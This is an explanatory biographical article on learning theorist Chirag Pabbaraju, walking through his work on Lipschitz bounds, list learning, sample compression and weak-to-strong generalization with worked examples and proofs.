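# Chirag Pabbaraju: learning theory and weak-to-strong generalization

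## Education and early research, to 2021

Chirag Pabbaraju is a PhD student at Stanford University, co-advised by Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant. Pabbaraju works in learning theory, the branch of computer science in which researchers prove what a method can learn from data and how many examples it needs. This work bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, mainly through two papers on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. People supervising AI systems more capable than themselves would be in the weaker model's position. Both papers, one written with Charikar and Kirankumar Shiragur and the other with Abhijeet Mulgund, prove how much the strong model gains under stated assumptions. Most of Pabbaraju's other papers concern learning theory and algorithms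 more generally.

### Terms from learning theory

A learning method receives examples, each an input paired with its correct label or value, and returns a function that makes predictions on new inputs. The method picks this function from a set called the hypothesis class. For example, if a method predicts a flat's rent from its floor area and its hypothesis class contains only straight lines, it can never return a curve, however many flats are in the data.

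Choosing among the lines requires a measure of error. The usual one for numerical predictions is squared loss, the average of the squared differences between predictions and correct values. A line that misses one rent by $100 and another by $300 has a squared loss of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, in units of $100 squared. The training error is this average over the examples in the data. The true error is the average over all the flats the function might have to price, which can't be computed exactly because most of those flats are not in the data.

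Generalization is how well a learned function performs on data outside its training set, and a low training error doesn't guarantee good generalization. For example, given the sizes and rents of twenty flats, all of different sizes, some polynomial of degree nineteen or less fits every rent with zero training error, but it may predict absurd rents for sizes in between.

Theorists therefore look for generalization bounds, which cap the true error in terms of the training error. In the simplest case the class holds N functions, the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and the method has n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

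true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and 95% probability, the added term is about 0.022. The bound loosens as the class grows and tightens with more examples. Neural networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so theorists have to measure its flexibility by something other than the number of functions. One candidate is how sharply a network's output can change, the subject of Pabbaraju's main paper from this period.

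### From Goa to Microsoft Research India

Pabbaraju's personal web page lists undergraduate study at the Goa campus of BITS Pilani, an Indian university of science and technology, and then a research fellowship at Microsoft Research India under Prateek Jain. Pabbaraju then earned a master's degree in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, mentored by Zico Kolter and Andrej Risteski.

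The Microsoft work was applied. *Multiple Instance Learning for Efficient Sequential Data Classification on Resource-constrained Devices* (Dennis, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses how very small devices can recognize a spoken keyword or a gesture in a stream of sensor data. The standard approach slides a window along the stream and classifies each window, so a large model has to process a long stretch of data repeatedly. The group relied on the fact that the signature of a keyword or gesture fills only a small part of the window and can often be identified from its beginning.

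Their method, EMI-RNN, trains a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. It uses multiple-instance learning, a technique for data in which one label covers a group of items but applies to only some of them. Here the group is a window labeled "gesture", and most of the short pieces in it contain no gesture. The method combines this with early prediction, so the network can stop before the end of the data. In the published conference reviews, one reviewer said the method reduced computation by about 80%, with the same or marginally better accuracy.

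In 2019, Pabbaraju, Jain and six others presented GesturePod at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. GesturePod attaches to a blind person's white cane and runs gesture recognition on the device itself. Pabbaraju and Jain also wrote a preprint on learning functions whose input is a set.

### Lipschitz bounds for equilibrium models

At Carnegie Mellon, Pabbaraju, Wang and Kolter wrote *Efficient semidefinite-programming-based inference for binary and multi-class MRFs* (2020), which uses a fast solver for semidefinite programs, a kind of convex optimization problem, to estimate probabilities and most likely states in models of many interdependent variables, such as the labels of an image's pixels. *Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models*, by Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (ICLR 2021), is closer to learning theory. It bounds how sharply the output of one unusual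 type of neural network can change as its input changes.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. It limits how far the output can move per unit of movement in the input. For a network of stacked layers, the simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58, and a hundred give about 4 × 10¹⁷, which is too large to be useful. A deep equilibrium model is in effect infinitely deep, so it was unclear how bounds of this kind could apply to it.

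Such a model has one layer, which it could in principle apply forever:

z ← σ(Wz + Ux + b).

Here x is the input, z is the vector of hidden units, W and U are weight matrices, and b is a bias vector. The activation σ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An equation solver directly finds a fixed point, a vector z that this update leaves unchanged, and a final linear layer, Cz + c, turns it into scores for the possible labels.

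The trouble is that a fixed point may not exist, or there may be several. One hidden unit is enough to show this. The equation z = max(0, 2z + 1) has no solution, while z = max(0, 2z − 1) has two, 0 and 1. In 2020 Winston and Kolter, in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, removed the problem with a condition called strong monotonicity. It requires a number m > 0 such that every vector d satisfies

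⟨(I − W)d, d⟩ ≥ m‖d‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ⟨·,·⟩ the inner product. With one hidden unit this is just 1 − W ≥ m, which rules out W = 2. When the condition holds, every input has exactly one fixed point.

Ordinary training tends to push W outside the permitted region, so Winston and Kolter wrote W as (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ and trained the matrices A and B instead. Substituting this form makes the left side of the condition equal to m‖d‖² + ‖Ad‖², because the B terms cancel, so the condition holds for any A and B. Finding the unique fixed point still requires a suitable solver. With W = −3 and the other terms adding up to 1, the fixed point is 1/4, but repeatedly applying the full update from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Damped updates, which go only part of the way at each step, converge if the steps are small enough.

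The bound on the Lipschitz constant follows from the same condition in a few lines. Let g be the part of the layer's sum that ReLU removes, that is, Wz + Ux + b minus z. For each hidden unit, g is zero when the unit is active and zero or negative when it is not. Take two inputs x and x′ with fixed points z and z′, and let d = z − z′. Subtracting one fixed-point equation from the other gives

(I − W)d + (g − g′) = U(x − x′).

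Now take the inner product of both sides with d. Strong monotonicity makes the first term at least m‖d‖². The second term cannot be negative: if a unit is active for only one of the inputs, its value of z and its value of g are both at least as large there as for the other input, and in every other case its contribution is zero. The right side is at most ‖U‖ ‖x − x′‖ ‖d‖, where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector. Dividing through by m‖d‖ leaves

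‖z − z′‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) ‖x − x′‖.

So the hidden units have a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖U‖/m, and the last layer multiplies this by at most ‖C‖. This bound does not depend on depth. A designer can choose m before training, which gives direct but incomplete control over the network's sensitivity, since ‖U‖ and ‖C‖ can still grow during training. Pabbaraju and colleagues found that their bounds were small compared with those for similar standard networks, and showed how to constrain the constant even in models with convolutions at several scales. Havens, Araujo and colleagues later showed that monotone equilibrium models and several other designs with built-in Lipschitz limits are special cases of a single family.

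### The bound in practice

Within months, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021) independently tested the formula in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*. They trained a monotone equilibrium model with 87 hidden units and m = 20 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The formula gave an upper bound of 4.80 on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, from image to scores. Adding a vector of length 0.1 to a rescaled input image therefore moves the vector of ten scores by at most 0.1 × 4.80 = 0.48. No single score can change by more than 0.48, so the predicted digit stays the same if the top score exceeds the second-highest by more than 0.96.

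That proof covers every alteration of that size, including ones that an attacker designs to fool the network. It also takes very little computation, because it needs only the norms of two matrices and the value of m. Chen and colleagues' own method, which solves a large optimization problem, took about half an hour on a laptop and lowered the figure only from 4.80 to 4.67. Both numbers are upper limits, so the network's actual constant may be lower.

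They then counted how many of the first 100 test images each method could certify, meaning prove that the label could not be changed. The comparison includes a slower method of theirs that examines each image separately, and a simulated attack that searches for a damaging alteration. Sizes are on the pixel scale before rescaling.

| Permitted alteration | Certified with the ‖U‖/m bound | Certified with Chen and colleagues' Lipschitz method | Certified image by image | Withstood the attack |
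|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length up to 0.1 | 91% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.01 | 0% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 82% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The simple formula works well when the total size of the alteration is limited. It misses eight images that the slower method certifies, but the slower method takes about 1,350 seconds per image. The formula fails completely when every pixel may change a little. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and converting the bound to this kind of alteration multiplies it by √784 = 28. At 0.01 per pixel, the formula fails because its bound is too loose, since the slower method shows that nearly all the images are safe. At 0.1 per pixel, the network itself is fragile, and the attack succeeded on 85% of the images.

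The formula was the only certification tool available for these models when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper. On a web page for the paper, Chen still describes the formula as the pioneering approach and names a 2023 method by Müller and colleagues as the state of the art.

### From changed weights to generalization

Pabbaraju and colleagues also bounded how far the output moves when the weights change and the input stays fixed. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) gives a short proof of such a bound, using the same steps as the argument above. If W changes by ΔW, with ‖ΔW‖ < m, the fixed point moves by at most ‖ΔW‖/m times the length of the new fixed point.

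Li and colleagues pointed out that the 2021 perturbation bound assumes the value of m after the change is known. They proved that m falls by at most ‖ΔW‖, and used this to study networks whose weights are rounded to save memory. On their MNIST network, which had m = 0.227, the solver diverged with three- or four-bit weights and converged with five or more bits. The earlier formula divides ‖U‖ by m, so it multiplies ‖U‖ by about 4.4 for this network, whereas it divides ‖U‖ by 20 for Chen and colleagues' network.

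Sensitivity to the weights is also what connects the paper to generalization. Pabbaraju and colleagues used their bounds to derive a generalization bound of the PAC-Bayes type, which applies to infinite hypothesis classes. In this approach the analyst fixes a probability distribution P over weights before looking at the data, and training leads to a second distribution Q. A standard version of the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the errors averaged over Q satisfy

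true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from P, and it replaces the ln N term in the simpler bound.

The theorem covers networks with randomly drawn weights, but a user runs one particular network. The usual way to extend it to that network is to let Q be the trained weights plus a little random noise, and to show that the noise hardly changes the output. A network that is less sensitive to its weights can tolerate more noise, which generally allows a smaller KL term and so a tighter bound. In comparable bounds for layered networks, the sensitivity grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee weakens as networks get deeper. The bound that Pabbaraju and colleagues derived does not depend on depth. It can still be numerically large, because it depends on the size of the weights and the value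 of m.

Pabbaraju also worked with Risteski, Holden Lee, Anish Sevekari and others on the theory of generative models, which learn a probability distribution from data. This work led to papers on normalizing flows (2021), noise-contrastive estimation (2023) and score matching (2023). The 2023 papers appeared after Pabbaraju moved to Stanford.

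## List learning and sample compression at Stanford, 2021 to 2024

In March 2026 Pabbaraju was, according to a personal web page, a fifth-year PhD student in Stanford's computer science theory group, under Charikar and Valiant. The page gives no start date, but a fifth year in 2025–26 suggests a start in autumn 2021. Two of the main papers from these years examine which hypothesis classes a method can learn at all when there are many possible labels, and whether it can always reduce its data to a few examples.

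### Which classes are learnable

Leslie Valiant's 1984 PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework makes the question precise. The correct function belongs to the hypothesis class but is otherwise unknown, and the method receives only independent examples from an unknown distribution. The class is learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some number of examples is enough for the method to reach a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the correct function and the distribution.

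With two labels, the answer depends on one number, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if its functions produce every possible combination of labels on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, each function in the class of intervals on a line labels the points inside its interval 1 and the points outside it 0. Intervals shatter any two points but no three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 2.

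If a class shatters sets of every size, the labels a method has seen may give no information about the ones it hasn't. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the class can label m points in at most (m + 1)^d ways. For example, intervals can label ten points in only 56 of the 1,024 possible ways. An infinite class then behaves much like a finite one, with roughly d ln m replacing the ln N term in the simple generalization bound. The best methods need a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

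Many tasks have more than two labels, and some, such as predicting the next word, have no obvious upper limit. The Natarajan dimension, from the late 1980s, extends the VC dimension to these tasks. It is the size of the largest set of points that can each be given two candidate labels so that the class contains every combination of them. When the number of labels is finite, this dimension determines whether a class is learnable. In 2022 Brukhim, Carmon, Dinur, Moran and Yehudayoff showed that it fails to do so for infinitely many labels, by constructing a class with Natarajan dimension 1 that no method can learn. They proved that the DS dimension, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had introduced in 2014, determines learnability even then.

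The DS dimension relaxes the requirement that every combination appear. A class DS-shatters a set of points if it contains a finite collection of label patterns in which, for every pattern and every point, another pattern in the collection differs at that point alone. For example, on two points, each of the six patterns (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1) has another that differs only in the first label and another that differs only in the second, so the DS dimension is 2. But no choice of two labels per point gives all four combinations, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1. When there are only two labels, DS-shattering is the same as ordinary shattering.

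### Learning with a short list

A method that can't reliably name the correct label may still be able to give a short list that contains it, which could be enough for a doctor weighing possible diagnoses. In *A Characterization of List Learnability* (2022), Charikar and Pabbaraju worked out when this is possible. The paper appeared at STOC 2023, a leading theoretical computer science conference.

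In k-list learning, the method outputs at most k labels for each input and errs only if the correct label is not among them. Learnability is otherwise defined the same way, and k stays fixed no matter how small the required error is. Charikar and Pabbaraju defined the k-DS dimension by requiring at least k neighbors at every point, where the DS dimension requires at least one. They proved that a class is k-list learnable if and only if its k-DS dimension is finite.

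A simplified version of an example from their paper uses three labels and lists of two. The inputs are the positive integers. The first three can have any label from 1 to 3, every later one has label 1 or 2, and the class contains every such labeling.

No method can learn this class with single predictions. Suppose the distribution is uniform over 2n of the later inputs and the method is trained on n examples. At least half of those inputs are missing from its data, and if the correct function is chosen at random, any guess about a missing input is wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore at least 1/4, however large n is.

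With lists of two, the method can answer {1, 2} for every later input and always be right. It can miss only on the first three inputs, and only until their labels appear in the data. After 100 examples, its expected error is at most about 1.1% under any distribution. The 2-DS dimension of the class is 3, because each of the 27 patterns on the first three inputs has two neighbors at each input, while a later input has only one alternative label. If every input could have any of the three labels, the 2-DS dimension would be infinite and lists of two would fail as well.

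### Why the dimension decides the matter

The proof that an infinite k-DS dimension prevents learning works much like this example. Suppose the class k-DS-shatters m points. Draw the correct function at random from the shattering collection, and draw m − 1 training inputs and one test input uniformly from the m points. With probability at least 1/e, about 37%, the test input is not in the training data. Even given the labels of all the other points, a method would have at least k + 1 equally likely labels to choose from for the test input, so a list of k misses with probability at least 1/(k + 1). The expected error is therefore at least 1/(e(k + 1)), or about 12% for lists of two. If the dimension is infinite, this holds for every m, so more data never brings the error below that level.

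The other direction is harder. Charikar and Pabbaraju adapted the approach of Brukhim and colleagues, which uses a structure called the one-inclusion graph. The graph lists every pattern of labels that the class can produce on the m training inputs and the new input. For each of these m + 1 points, it groups together the patterns that agree on all the other points. The training labels narrow the possibilities to one group, whose patterns differ only in the label of the new input, and the method must choose at most k of them. It makes its choices for every group in advance. Because the examples are independent, each of the m + 1 points is equally likely to be the new one. The correct pattern belongs to m + 1 groups, one for each point, so if the method's choices omit it from r of them, the expected error is r/(m + 1).

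It remains to keep r small for every pattern. This is easy on d + 1 points, where d is the k-DS dimension. Some pattern must belong to at most d groups with more than k members, since otherwise the class would k-DS-shatter all d + 1 points. One can set this pattern aside, make choices for the remaining patterns in the same way, and then put it back. Every group with at most k members can include it, so the choices omit it from at most d groups. But r = d on d + 1 points guarantees a success rate of only 1/(d + 1).

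The method succeeds more often if it trains on every subset of d examples from a larger sample and merges the resulting lists, but this can make the list much longer. With d + t examples, the merged list contains the correct label with probability at least (t + 1)/(d + t + 1). For d = 3, k = 2 and t = 3, the success rate is at least 4/7, but the list may have 40 labels.

Charikar and Pabbaraju then cut the list back to k. They repeat the merging step on the training examples that it misses until the lists cover all of them. Each input now has a finite number k′ of candidate labels, so they can count patterns, and k′ grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The count is polynomial for two labels, but here it can reach kᵐ, because a class that allows any of k labels at every point has that many patterns and is still trivial to learn with lists of k. Their counting lemma shows that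 a class of finite dimension has not too many more than kᵐ patterns, and far fewer than (k + 1)ᵐ on large samples. That keeps r below 240k⁴d ln k′, so the error falls almost in proportion to 1/m. Finally, they change the method so that it builds its lists from a small part of the training data, which is enough to guarantee generalization.

The resulting error after m examples is at most of order (k⁶d^1.5 + ln(1/δ))/m, up to logarithmic factors. *Multiclass Boosting* (2023) gave another proof that a finite k-DS dimension suffices for list learning, by combining many weak learners into a strong one.

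The original bound was far from optimal. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, replaced k⁶d^1.5 with d and removed the logarithmic factors. The new bound matches the lower bound up to a constant. For lists of two and dimension 3, this reduces the term from about 333 to 3, ignoring constants. The proof builds on a 2026 result by Hanneke and colleagues and confirms a 2014 conjecture by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz that the density of the one-inclusion graph, roughly the number of links per pattern, never exceeds a constant times the DS dimension. Low density allows good choices on samples of any size, so the method no longer needs very long lists.

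### Compressing a sample

A sample compression scheme keeps a few training examples, sometimes with a short string of extra bits, and uses them to recover the labels of all the others. Intervals again give a simple case. Suppose the inputs are 2, 3, 5, 8, 11 and 12, and the correct interval contains 5, 8 and 11. The scheme keeps only 5 and 11, the outermost points with label 1, and reconstructs the interval between them, which correctly gives 8 the label 1 and 2, 3 and 12 the label 0. Two examples are enough for a sample of any size. If no point has label 1, the scheme keeps nothing and labels everything 0.

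Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1986 that compression implies learnability. For any fixed choice of k of the m training examples, the function reconstructed from them doesn't depend on the other m − k, so those can be used to test it. The k examples can be chosen in at most about mᵏ ways, so k ln m replaces ln N in the generalization bound.

They also asked the converse question, whether every learnable class has a compression scheme of bounded size. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that this is true for two labels. Their scheme has size 2^O(d), where d is the VC dimension, regardless of the number of examples m. For unlimited labels, Brukhim and colleagues had already used compression in their learning method, but their scheme's size grew with a power of log m.

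Pabbaraju (2023), in *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression*, proved that the size of a compression scheme must sometimes grow with m. The paper constructs a class that has DS dimension 1, and is therefore learnable, but for which every compression scheme must keep at least about log m examples or extra bits. More exactly, the size is at least of order (log m)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) vanishes as m grows. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ALT 2024, a conference on algorithmic learning theory.

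The construction starts from partial functions, which leave some inputs without a label. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran had found a class of these that is hard to compress, using a graph whose edges split into n pieces. Each piece has a left side and a right side, and every vertex on the left connects to every vertex on the right. The n pieces are the inputs, and each vertex defines a function that outputs 0 on pieces where the vertex is on the left, outputs 1 where it is on the right, and is undefined where it doesn't appear.

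In a triangle with corners A, B and C, for example, piece 1 connects A on the left to B and C on the right, and piece 2 connects B to C.

| Vertex | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Labels after Pabbaraju's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | none | 0, 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |

The partial functions have dimension 1 for any such graph. Shattering two pieces would require one vertex on the left in both and another on the right in both. The edge between them would then belong to both pieces, but each edge belongs to only one.

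Compression is hard because any scheme for these functions also gives a coloring of the graph, in which connected vertices have different colors. Two connected vertices have opposite labels on the piece that contains their edge, so the scheme must reconstruct different functions for them, and each reconstructed function can serve as a color. A scheme of size k has only about n^O(k) possible messages about n inputs, so it gives at most that many colors. Balodis and colleagues had proved that some graphs with n pieces need n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) colors, so k must be nearly as large as log n.

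Pabbaraju's contribution was to turn the partial functions into ordinary ones without losing learnability. Each function fills all its gaps with a new label that no other function uses, as A does with the label 2. Any scheme that compresses the completed class also compresses the partial one, so the lower bound carries over. The DS dimension stays at 1 because no pattern containing a new label has a neighbor that keeps that label and differs elsewhere.

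This step needs infinitely many labels. Pabbaraju showed that filling the gaps from any finite set of labels makes the class unlearnable, so the lower bound would not apply to learnable classes. The paper also explains why the two-label proof doesn't extend to unlimited labels. Moran and Yehudayoff reconstruct labels by a majority vote among functions, and they limit the number of voters using the VC dimension of the "dual" class, in which functions and inputs swap roles. This dual dimension is below 2^(d+1) for two labels, but with unlimited labels it can be infinite even when the DS dimension is 1.

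The theorem therefore shows that not every learnable class has a compression scheme whose size depends only on the DS dimension. Schemes that grow slowly with the sample remain possible, and the lack of a fixed-size scheme doesn't make a class harder to learn. Pabbaraju's 2026 paper settled the rate of growth. For a class of DS dimension d and a sample of m examples, a scheme of size proportional to d log m always exists, and for every d some class requires one that large.

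### The compression conjecture in late 2026

For two labels, the main open question is how large a compression scheme must be. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a size proportional to the VC dimension d is always enough. Some classes need d examples, and nobody has found one that needs more. The best general bound remained exponential in d until November 2026, when Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits suffice. A multi-agent system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the result autonomously.

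The new scheme also takes a vote among functions in the class, but it specifies the voters more compactly. It keeps a set of inputs without their labels. For each labeling of these inputs that the class allows, the first matching function in a fixed order becomes a voter. A smaller set of labeled examples, with size of order d log d, determines how much each vote counts. This avoids the dual dimension, which was the source of the exponential size. The constants in the proof are large, so the improvement is in how the size grows with d.

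This settles a weaker conjecture, that a size polynomial in d is enough. The original conjecture is still open. Li addressed it in *Labeled Compression Schemes for Concept Classes of Finite Functions* in March 2026, but *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* still listed it as open in October 2026, and Cai and colleagues also describe it as unresolved.

The new bound also helps answer a question from Pabbaraju's 2023 paper about how the required compression size depends on the number of labels, c. When c is finite, learnable classes do have compression schemes of bounded size. But for a fixed Natarajan dimension, the best known upper bound was a power of c, while the lower bound didn't grow with c at all. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) raised the lower bound to order √(log c), using graphs that need as many colors as possible for their number of pieces.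 The scheme of Cai and colleagues extends to many labels, and combining it with a standard inequality between dimensions lowers the upper bound to (log c)², up to smaller factors. So the required size grows with the number of labels, but only as a power of log c.

### Credit attribution and list regression

*Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (2024), by Pabbaraju, Livni, Moran and others, studies algorithms that may freely use k chosen data points, with their owners' permission and perhaps for payment, while no other point significantly influences the output. With k = 0 this is differential privacy, and if the algorithm picks the k points itself, the framework includes a stable form of sample compression. *A Characterization of List Regression* (2024), by Pabbaraju and Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar, extends list learning from labels to numerical predictions. One of its example classes resembles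 the three-label example above, with the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 available at the first three inputs and only 0.1 and 0.2 at later ones.

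## A theorem on learning from weaker models, 2024

In 2024 Charikar, Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur studied how a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, which include mistakes, unlike the labels in list learning and sample compression. Their paper, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proves a lower limit on how much the strong model improves on the weaker one. The question came from experiments at OpenAI in December 2023.

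### The OpenAI experiments

AI companies align chatbots largely by having people rate answers and training the models to give the kind that people prefer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argued that this could fail once models do things that people can't evaluate, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. They could not test this directly, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. In its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI asked whether small models can supervise large ones.

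The group finetuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and finetuned a large model on those labels alone. They also finetuned the large model on correct labels to estimate its ceiling, the best it could do. Their score is the fraction of the gap between the small model's performance and this ceiling that the large model recovers when trained on the small model's labels. For example, if the small model is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model reaches 70% with the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

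The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. Results were weakest in reward modeling, the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where the large model usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Current alignment methods depend on this task.

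In nearly every setting, the strong model still beat its supervisor. Burns and colleagues wrote that the reason is not obvious, since a strong model with unlimited data could reproduce the weak labels exactly, mistakes included. They found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. They also tried an extra training term that reinforces the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also lowered the agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

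Two differences from the real problem may make these results too optimistic. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4's pretraining data also contained human-level work on many of the tasks, which may have made its ability to do them easy to bring out. Superhuman models may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

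### What is known of the paper's origin

Pabbaraju does not appear to have published a first-person account of how the project began, so this account relies on the papers. Pabbaraju's web page lists the paper at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, along with a statistics paper with Shiragur and Valiant. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma for discussions and credit Charikar's and Valiant's Simons Investigator Awards for funding.

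The abstract begins with how hard it is for people to evaluate and align near-superhuman language models, and gives humans as an example of a weak model. The conclusion is technical and does not return to alignment. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) described weak-to-strong generalization as central to the eventual goal of superalignment, in which human supervision would produce AI with superhuman skills and human principles. They said it was imperative to understand theoretically when and how such generalization occurs.

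### What Theorem 1 states

The theorem treats a model as a representation (the internal features it computes from an input) and a small final layer. Pretraining produces the representation, and finetuning fits the final layer. The strong model's representation stays fixed while its final layer learns from the weak model's labels. The predictions are numbers, and the error is squared loss.

Two quantities describe the outcome. The misfit is the strong model's remaining error on the weak labels after it has trained on them. The gain is the weak model's true error minus the strong model's. Theorem 1 gives the inequality

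strong model's true error ≤ weak model's true error − misfit,

so the gain is at least the misfit. A strong model that ends up 3 units of squared loss away from its supervisor's labels is at least 3 units more accurate than the supervisor.

Theorem 1 makes three assumptions about the strong model. The first, realizability, is that the correct function is in the model's hypothesis class, which here is the set of functions it can form by changing its final layer. The second, convexity, is that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear final layers satisfy this because an average of linear functions is linear. The third is that the strong model finds the function in its class that best fits the weak labels over all possible inputs, which would take unlimited data.

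The theorem assumes nothing about the weak model. Its labels may be wrong in any pattern, and the inequality still holds.

### The proof

Write t for the correct function, w for the weak model's labels and s for the function the strong model learns. E[·] is the average over inputs. Since t − w = (t − s) + (s − w), squaring and averaging gives

E[(t − w)²] = E[(t − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)].

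The left side is the weak model's error, and the right side contains the strong model's error, the misfit and a cross term. The theorem follows if the cross term is not negative.

Consider the function s + λ(t − s), which moves a fraction λ of the way from s toward t. Realizability puts t in the class, so convexity puts this mixture there too. But s already fits the weak labels as well as any function in the class can, so the mixture fits them no better:

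E[(s + λ(t − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²].

Expanding the left side, canceling E[(s − w)²] and dividing by λ leaves

λE[(t − s)²] + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.

This holds for every λ between 0 and 1. As λ approaches 0, the first term goes to 0, so the cross term can't be negative, which completes the proof.

The argument is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Each function is a point, and the squared distance between two functions is their mean squared difference. Training on the weak labels projects w onto a convex set, so s is the point in the set nearest to w. The correct function t also lies in the set, so the triangle tsw has an angle of at least 90° at s. The squared length of the side from t to w is therefore at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two sides.

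### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs and the correct values are (2, 2). The weak model labels them (3, 5), so its error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The strong model must output the same value for both inputs.

If any constant is allowed, it learns 4, the average of the weak labels. Its misfit is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and its true error is 4, so the gain equals the misfit. The table shows what happens when the permitted constants change.

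| Constants allowed | Constant learned | Misfit | Weak error − misfit | Strong model's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| At most 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Only 2 or 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| At least 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

With constants of at most 3, the gain is 4, twice the misfit. Each of the last two rows violates one assumption. The set {2, 5} contains the correct answer but isn't convex, since it leaves out the values in between. The constants from 5 upward form a convex set but don't include 2. In both cases the strong model does worse than its supervisor, and the inequality fails.

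The first row also shows where the improvement comes from. The weak model's errors are 1 and 3, an overestimate of 2 on both inputs plus deviations of −1 and +1. A constant can reproduce the shared overestimate but not the deviations, so the strong model keeps an error of 4 and removes an error of 1. Li and Cai (2026) generalize this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. When the class consists of all linear combinations of some fixed features and contains the correct function, the gain equals the misfit exactly.

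So the strong model removes only mistakes that its final layer can't express. If a weak model overestimates every flat's rent by $200, a strong model that fits a line will copy the whole error, so there is no misfit and no gain. A strong model whose final layer could fit every weak label exactly would also gain nothing. The strong model benefits when its representation lets the final layer easily express the correct function but not the weak model's mistakes.

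### Imperfect representations and limited data

Theorem 2 drops realizability and the assumption of unlimited data, but keeps convexity and requires all the values to lie in a bounded range. Let ε be the lowest true error that any function in the strong model's class achieves, n the number of weakly labeled examples, and C a measure of how complex the class is. With probability at least 1 − δ,

strong model's true error ≤ weak model's true error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((ln(1/δ)/n)^¼).

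The extra terms can be large compared with the misfit, and the O(·) notation hides constant factors. One of the terms that depend on ε is 2√(ε × weak error), which is about 0.45 when the weak error is 5 and ε is only 0.01. Halving the terms that depend on n takes 16 times as many examples, because the usual generalization error falls as 1/√n and the proof takes a further square root when it converts closeness between two functions into closeness between their errors.

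An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that ε can matter for language models. On a subset of their tasks, training only a linear final layer on correct labels gave an average accuracy of 72%, while finetuning the whole model gave 82%, so the fixed features did not make the correct answer fully available to a linear layer. Accuracy rose to 78% when they finetuned the whole model on weak labels before fitting a linear layer to correct ones. Ordinary finetuning improves the representation during training, which the theorem does not model.

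### The experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the prediction on artificial data, where they knew the correct function. They generated target features with a random five-layer network. They then pretrained a two-layer network as the weak model and an eight-layer network as the strong one, using ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. Next, they created 100 new tasks, each a random linear function of the target features. For each task, they trained the weak model's final layer on 2,000 correctly labeled examples, then trained the strong model's final layer on the weak model's labels for 2,000 new inputs.

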